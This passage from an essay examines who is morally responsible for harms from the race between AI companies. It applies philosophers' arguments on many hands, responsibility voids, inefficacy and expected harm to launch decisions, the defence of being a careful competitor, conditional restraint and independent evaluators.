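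How much harm a lost week does depends on how people would have used it. At the racing speed in Gan's baseline, a month's difference in finishing time changes cumulative hazard by 8.3 per cent. If all three labs finished a week earlier, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 75.5 per cent. If safety research taught the labs nothing, finishing a week earlier would instead lower the risk, because they would spend less time exposed to dangerous models.

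### Rivals who make up their own minds

Unlike Billy's rock, which follows from his throw, B's launch depends on a decision that B could have made differently. A defendant can sometimes avoid liability by showing that the harm required a later event, such as another person's act. Wright and Puppe limit this defence to highly unexpected causes, and a rival's response to a launch is seldom highly unexpected. OpenAI, for example, hired forecasters to estimate how launching GPT-4 would affect racing. A court could therefore treat B's choice as free and still find that A should have expected it.

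Companies' choices also complicate the equations. Halpern restricts his analysis to models without feedback, but in a race, company A's launch affects company B, whose response affects A's next launch. An analyst can remove this feedback by giving each launch its own variable, so that A's March launch affects B's April launch, which affects A's May launch. But the analyst still needs an equation for each of these steps that describes what a company would have decided in circumstances that never arose.

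Even the best possible experiment would not supply that equation for a single case. Suppose researchers had removed every confounder from the launch data and found that B launches within a month in 70 of 100 situations if A has launched, and in 40 of 100 if A has not. A then launches, and B follows. If A's launch never leads B to hold back, it made the difference in 30 of the 70 cases, or 43 per cent. But if A sometimes beats B to a customer, or shows B a danger it had missed, B would not have made some of the 40 launches had A launched first. B might then launch whatever A does in as few as 10 of the 100 situations, and A's launch would have made the difference in 60 of the 70 cases, or 86 per cent.

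The same data are therefore consistent with any figure from 43 to 86 per cent, a range that includes an even chance. Wright and Puppe argue that courts should, and usually do, require an actual belief about what happened in the case before them, not just a statistic. Evidence from inside the rival company is the most likely source of such a belief. Google's memo ordering an answer to ChatGPT is evidence of why work on that answer became urgent, but not of when Google would otherwise have released a chatbot.

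## Who is responsible when each step was reasonable

Google's memo is evidence that ChatGPT made Google hurry, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI did anything wrong. OpenAI's staff badly underestimated how popular the chatbot would be, so they could hardly have foreseen the race that followed. People can help cause a harm without being to blame for it, and so many people take part in a race that it is hard to say who is to blame.

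### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the common responses, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official did, knew and could have done instead. Responsibility is harder to assign in a race between companies than in a government, because nobody is in charge of the race.

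A person is usually to blame for an outcome only if he contributed to it, could have foreseen it and had an alternative. Everyone in an AI race can dispute at least one of these conditions:

| Participant | Condition disputed | Likely defence | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Contribution | The project would have succeeded without me | Only if someone equally good would have done the work as quickly |
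| Investor | Foresight | I knew the growth plans, not what the models could do | It is enough to foresee the kind of harm that hurrying makes likely |
| Executive | Alternative | Rivals would have carried on, and the board could have replaced me | Longer tests or a smaller release may still have been possible |
| Government | Contribution | We built nothing | Failing to use a power to prevent harm can also contribute to it |

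Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, developed replies like these for disasters such as oil spills. To be responsible, an oil executive need not have foreseen which drilling team would skip a procedure, only that strong pressure to finish quickly makes such lapses likely. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. Regulators, for example, may have had to allow deep-water drilling, but they could have made the companies spend more on safety.

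Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. We may be unable to find anyone responsible for the AI race and still find the particular manager who left a week for testing GPT-4o. But Thompson accepts that even after we have blamed everyone as much as they deserve, the harm can be far larger than all their faults put together.

### A release that every director opposed

Imagine a company that may release a model only if its safeguards work, its weights are secure and its benefits exceed its harms. Each of its three directors doubts a different condition and accepts the other two. They vote on the conditions separately, and every condition passes two to one. The company releases the model, although all three directors think it should not.

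Philip Pettit argued that a group can be responsible for such a decision even though none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, replied that he reached this conclusion too quickly. Under a test they set out later, a person who can act deliberately is responsible for an outcome if he contributed to it and had another reasonable course of action that was less likely to contribute. Like Wright, they define a contribution as a necessary part of a sufficient set. Each director's two yes votes were necessary for their majorities, and each director could have voted no. The directors therefore escape responsibility only if it would have been unreasonable to vote against their honest opinion on a single condition.

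A true "responsibility void", where nobody is responsible for an outcome, is possible. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends go to different ones. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing the other place.

A developer in a race can usually make itself less likely to contribute to a dangerous capability by holding back a model, even if it can't stop the capability from arriving. The test for responsibility requires that the developer had an alternative, not that it controlled the outcome. So if two companies release models with the same dangerous capability a week apart, both can be responsible for its availability, even though neither could have prevented it alone.

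Companies in a race may be responsible for different things. Braham and van Hees proved that, for a large class of decision procedures in which nobody can dictate the outcome, the only way to rule out cases where nobody is responsible (voids) is to let different people be responsible for different features of the outcome (fragmentation). For example, one company might be responsible for when an ability became public, and another for the poor security that let criminals steal it.

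### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly says that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

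Thompson objects that if people can escape blame by saying someone else would have taken the job, everyone can. The scientist points to the next candidate, who can point to the one after, and nobody is responsible for the weapons. This is a good reason not to let the excuse cancel blame, but it does not show that refusing the job would have done any good.

Refusing may do no good. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) considers a case in which everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever one person does. It concludes that trying to cooperate is then pointless and that the others are at fault. The case is harder when each person acts correctly by his own moral theory and the group still causes harm. If every developer continues because the others will, but would stop if they stopped, no developer can be singled out as the one making restraint futile.

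The excuse that someone else would do the work is also weaker when replacement is uncertain. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, shows that a scientist's decision has no expected effect on the research if an equally capable replacement is certain. But if an engineer's work would bring a model forward by ten days, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the company would otherwise immediately find someone just as good, the engineer still brings the model forward by an expected one day. A leading laboratory is harder to replace than an engineer, because few others have the chips, staff and money. Venkatesh adds that a replacement might do more dangerous work, which would count in favour of taking the job.

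Glover looked for effects that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, make weapons work less respectable among colleagues and campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, the constant deception could affect the rest of his life. These effects often justify refusing, though Glover thought they could be outweighed, for example if the scientist had little influence, a large family to support and no other prospect of work.

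Glover was particularly interested in "spirals", in which the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. A technology race can work the same way, which is a problem for companies that use the excuse. If a company says that rivals' launches force it to hurry, it should expect its own launches to make them hurry too, so it can't treat what they do as fixed. A small company might follow the leaders without influencing them, but a leader can't easily claim to have no influence on its rivals.

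### Beans, torturers and drops of water

A participant who can't claim that someone else would have taken his place may still say that his own step was too small to matter. Glover tested this excuse with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's plate, and each plainly does harm. A week later they return, but they now have moral doubts and change their method. Every plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now claim that he did nobody any noticeable harm.

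Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the combined harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch per bandit. He called this the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that the principle applies where harm builds up gradually. It does not apply to an election, where a vote changes the result only if it tips the balance.

Derek Parfit told a similar story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the New Statesman (2025) recounts it. In the first version, each of a thousand torturers causes one victim severe pain by turning the switch on an instrument a thousand times. In the second, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. The second version is like Quinn's dial, except that a different person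 is responsible for each setting. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

This fits the intuition that both groups of torturers behave equally badly, but it is less clear what one developer should do as a result. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, points out that a group may have a duty to act differently even when it isn't obvious what each member should do, especially if a member's own duties conflict with the group's. He also rejects dividing responsibility for the result equally. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, equal division credits each person with five lives. The fifth person could then justify helping the group instead of saving someone else, even though the group did not need him.

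In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) gives another reason to doubt that joining a group matters in itself. Two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and a second puts in $10, which buys three bars. A third has only a quarter, which would bring the total to $15.25 and still buy only three bars. There seems to be no moral reason to add the quarter merely to take part.

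### A one in 25 chance of ordering 25 chickens

Kagan's own answer is to look at an act's expected effect. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. One customer in 25 triggers an order, and the rest make no difference. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 more to be raised and killed, which is an expected effect of one chicken. More generally, if one of *n* acts triggers a harm *B* and nobody knows which, each act has an expected harm of *B/n*.

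Nefsky objects that some harms may have no such trigger. She uses Parfit's example of 10,000 thirsty men in a desert and 10,000 people who each have a pint of water to give. If one pint is divided equally among the men, each gets a single extra drop, too little to change how thirsty he feels. Kagan and others reply that if no drop ever made a difference, 10,000 drops couldn't either. According to Venkatesh, Nefsky answers that this is an ancient unsolved paradox about vague boundaries, and that showing a view leads to the paradox isn't enough to refute it. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan by arguing that each pint either makes a very small difference or has a small chance of making a large one, and that the expected benefit is much the same either way.

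Nefsky's later objection, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, is more relevant to a race. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives her large car for fun most Sundays, with Ms Green, who rarely drives but occasionally does so to hike in the woods. If each of their drives produces the same emissions and the same pleasure, the expected-effect argument implies that either Green's drive is wrong or none of Lavish's are. Nefsky thinks we need a duty that leaves people some freedom about when to hold back. Comparing a company that launches every month with one that launches once a year could raise the same difficulty, since a review of one launch may not reveal what is wrong with the pattern.

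She also discusses Mark Budolfson's argument that one car trip makes little difference even if it pushes emissions past a climate threshold, because without the trip, other emissions would have crossed the threshold an imperceptible moment later. In technology race terms, the trip causes a tiny acceleration.

A release by a leading AI company can make a much larger difference than one driver does, because there are only a few such companies. Gan's figures imply that if one of three racing labs finished a month later and the others kept to their schedules, the probability of catastrophe would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. If racing carried a 10 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, it would fall by about 0.2 points. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that delay makes AI safer, but neither drop is imperceptible, so an argument that excuses one driver among billions may not excuse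 one of three labs.

Whether a release crosses a threshold also depends on what is released. The first open-weight model that lets amateurs carry out a serious attack could be like the chicken purchase that makes a shop order more, and nobody could recall the model. The twentieth model with the same ability might add almost nothing to that danger, though it could still speed up rivals or make the next release look normal. An engineer who improves one component by a fraction of a per cent is more like the person who adds a pint of water to a supply shared by many people, none of whom would notice the difference.

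Kagan imagines a light above the butcher's counter that turns yellow just before a purchase that will make the butcher place a new order. Companies test models partly to get such a warning, but the tests are imperfect and come too late for decisions about training. Without such a warning, a company has a reason to take into account the chance that its next step is the dangerous one, even if its last ten were harmless.

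### The case for being a careful competitor

A developer may accept that it speeds up the race and still argue that taking part improves the outcome. It can discover safeguards that rivals copy, show that careful products sell and persuade governments to act. If it left, less careful companies might hire its staff and take its customers. This is a better defence than saying that someone else would do the same work, because the developer is claiming to do the work differently.

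Suppose a race would carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe without a particular developer. If the developer's models and the extra speed it causes add 5 percentage points, but its research and influence remove 8, its participation lowers the risk to 27 per cent. If its research and influence remove only 2, the risk rises to 33 per cent. The defence depends on whether the developer removes more risk than it adds, and the developer can't establish that by showing only that its safety research is good.

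The company's defence would be stronger if there were evidence that rivals adopted its safeguards sooner than they otherwise would have, without speeding up in response to its products, or that the company needed its own frontier models to do its safety research. Evidence that an independent institute could have done the same research without selling a competing product would weaken the defence. The defence would fail if the company mainly made rivals hurry, or had to give up its own precautions to keep pace.

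The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, which is the kind of influence the defence predicts, although OpenAI might have admitted them anyway. But OpenAI also seems to have hurried the release of ChatGPT because it heard about Claude, which Anthropic was holding back. That episode suggests that one company's restraint may not lead others to hold back, and that a careful company can speed up a rival just by having a good model. Anthropic relied on a version of this defence when it ended its commitment to pause. A company that uses it should say in advance what evidence would make it leave the frontier, because otherwise it could justify almost any loosening of its rules as necessary to stay influential.

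Developers cannot all be more careful than the average of their rivals, but each can still reduce the total risk, given that the others are there. Suppose each lab's models create 10 points of risk, and its safety research removes 4 points from the risk created by each rival. One lab alone creates 10 points, two create 12 in total and three create 6. Each of the three can truthfully say that the risk would double if it left, but if all three stopped, there would be no risk from any of them.

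The defence can therefore justify a developer's decision to stay in a race without justifying the race itself. It gives the developer no reason to oppose an agreement for everyone to slow down, unless slowing down together would also mean losing something valuable, such as earlier medical treatments.

### Duties about the next step

We judge a past decision by what people could have known and done at the time. When they make the next one, they can use what they have learned since. OpenAI could fairly say it had not foreseen the response to ChatGPT, but it could not say the same about GPT-4, because it had commissioned forecasts of how that launch would affect racing.

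Nefsky makes a related distinction between an outcome that people can still influence and one that is already settled. If a perfectly reliable machine will fill the water cart anyway, giving a pint can't help the thirsty men, though there might be some other reason to give it. In a race, a capability may be certain to arrive eventually while its date, its safeguards and who gets it first remain open, so the argument that "it is coming anyway" applies only to whether it arrives.

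Before a launch, a company can forecast how rivals will respond, and afterward compare the forecast with what happened. This is worthwhile even if nobody can later prove why a particular rival acted. The company should also forecast the effect of waiting, since a delay could let a less careful rival set the standard.

Disclosure helps others make the same judgement. A company can report its forecasts, the baseline it uses for risk and any change to its safeguards. If publishing this information would help attackers or prompt rivals to hurry, the company may need to share it privately with a regulator or evaluator. Disclosing unreleased systems also makes conditional restraint easier to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

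An executive who claims to have no alternative to racing could offer conditional restraint, meaning that the company will slow down if named rivals do the same and someone can check. When two laboratories are a week apart, neither can delay a capability by more than a week by waiting alone. If each offers to wait a year only if the other does, neither loses its place in the race if the other refuses, and the capability is delayed by the full year if both accept. A serious offer needs dates, a way to verify that they are kept, and legal permission. Without these, the company is only saying that it would like others to slow down.

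Companies that say competition forces them to take risks have a duty to support a suitable common rule. Otherwise they help preserve the pressure they use as an excuse. They don't have to support every proposal, since a rule could be ineffective or protect incumbents without making anyone safer. Glover's discussion of fairness gives another reason not to take advantage of others' restraint. If one of several men pushing a car stops, the others have to push harder. Likewise, a company that keeps racing while its rivals slow down can take their customers and make their restraint more expensive.

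Researchers and investors can ask for forecasts, decline to help with a particular project, or vote against leaders who conceal risks, but they cannot impose a common rule. Governments can require the disclosures and give someone authority to act on them. Thompson proposed naming overseers who would be accountable for finding and correcting flaws in an organisation's design before those flaws led to another disaster. He still wanted investigators to examine individual mistakes, and he criticised the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge the people who had made key decisions.

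Thompson's overseers need to be independent and well informed, and these aims can conflict. An evaluator who works inside an AI company can see unreleased models and learn from staff, but may become reluctant to criticise colleagues or risk losing access. A government could pay the evaluator, guarantee that access and require the company to explain publicly whenever it rejects the evaluator's advice. This would add another person to the process, but people would know in advance what that person was responsible for.
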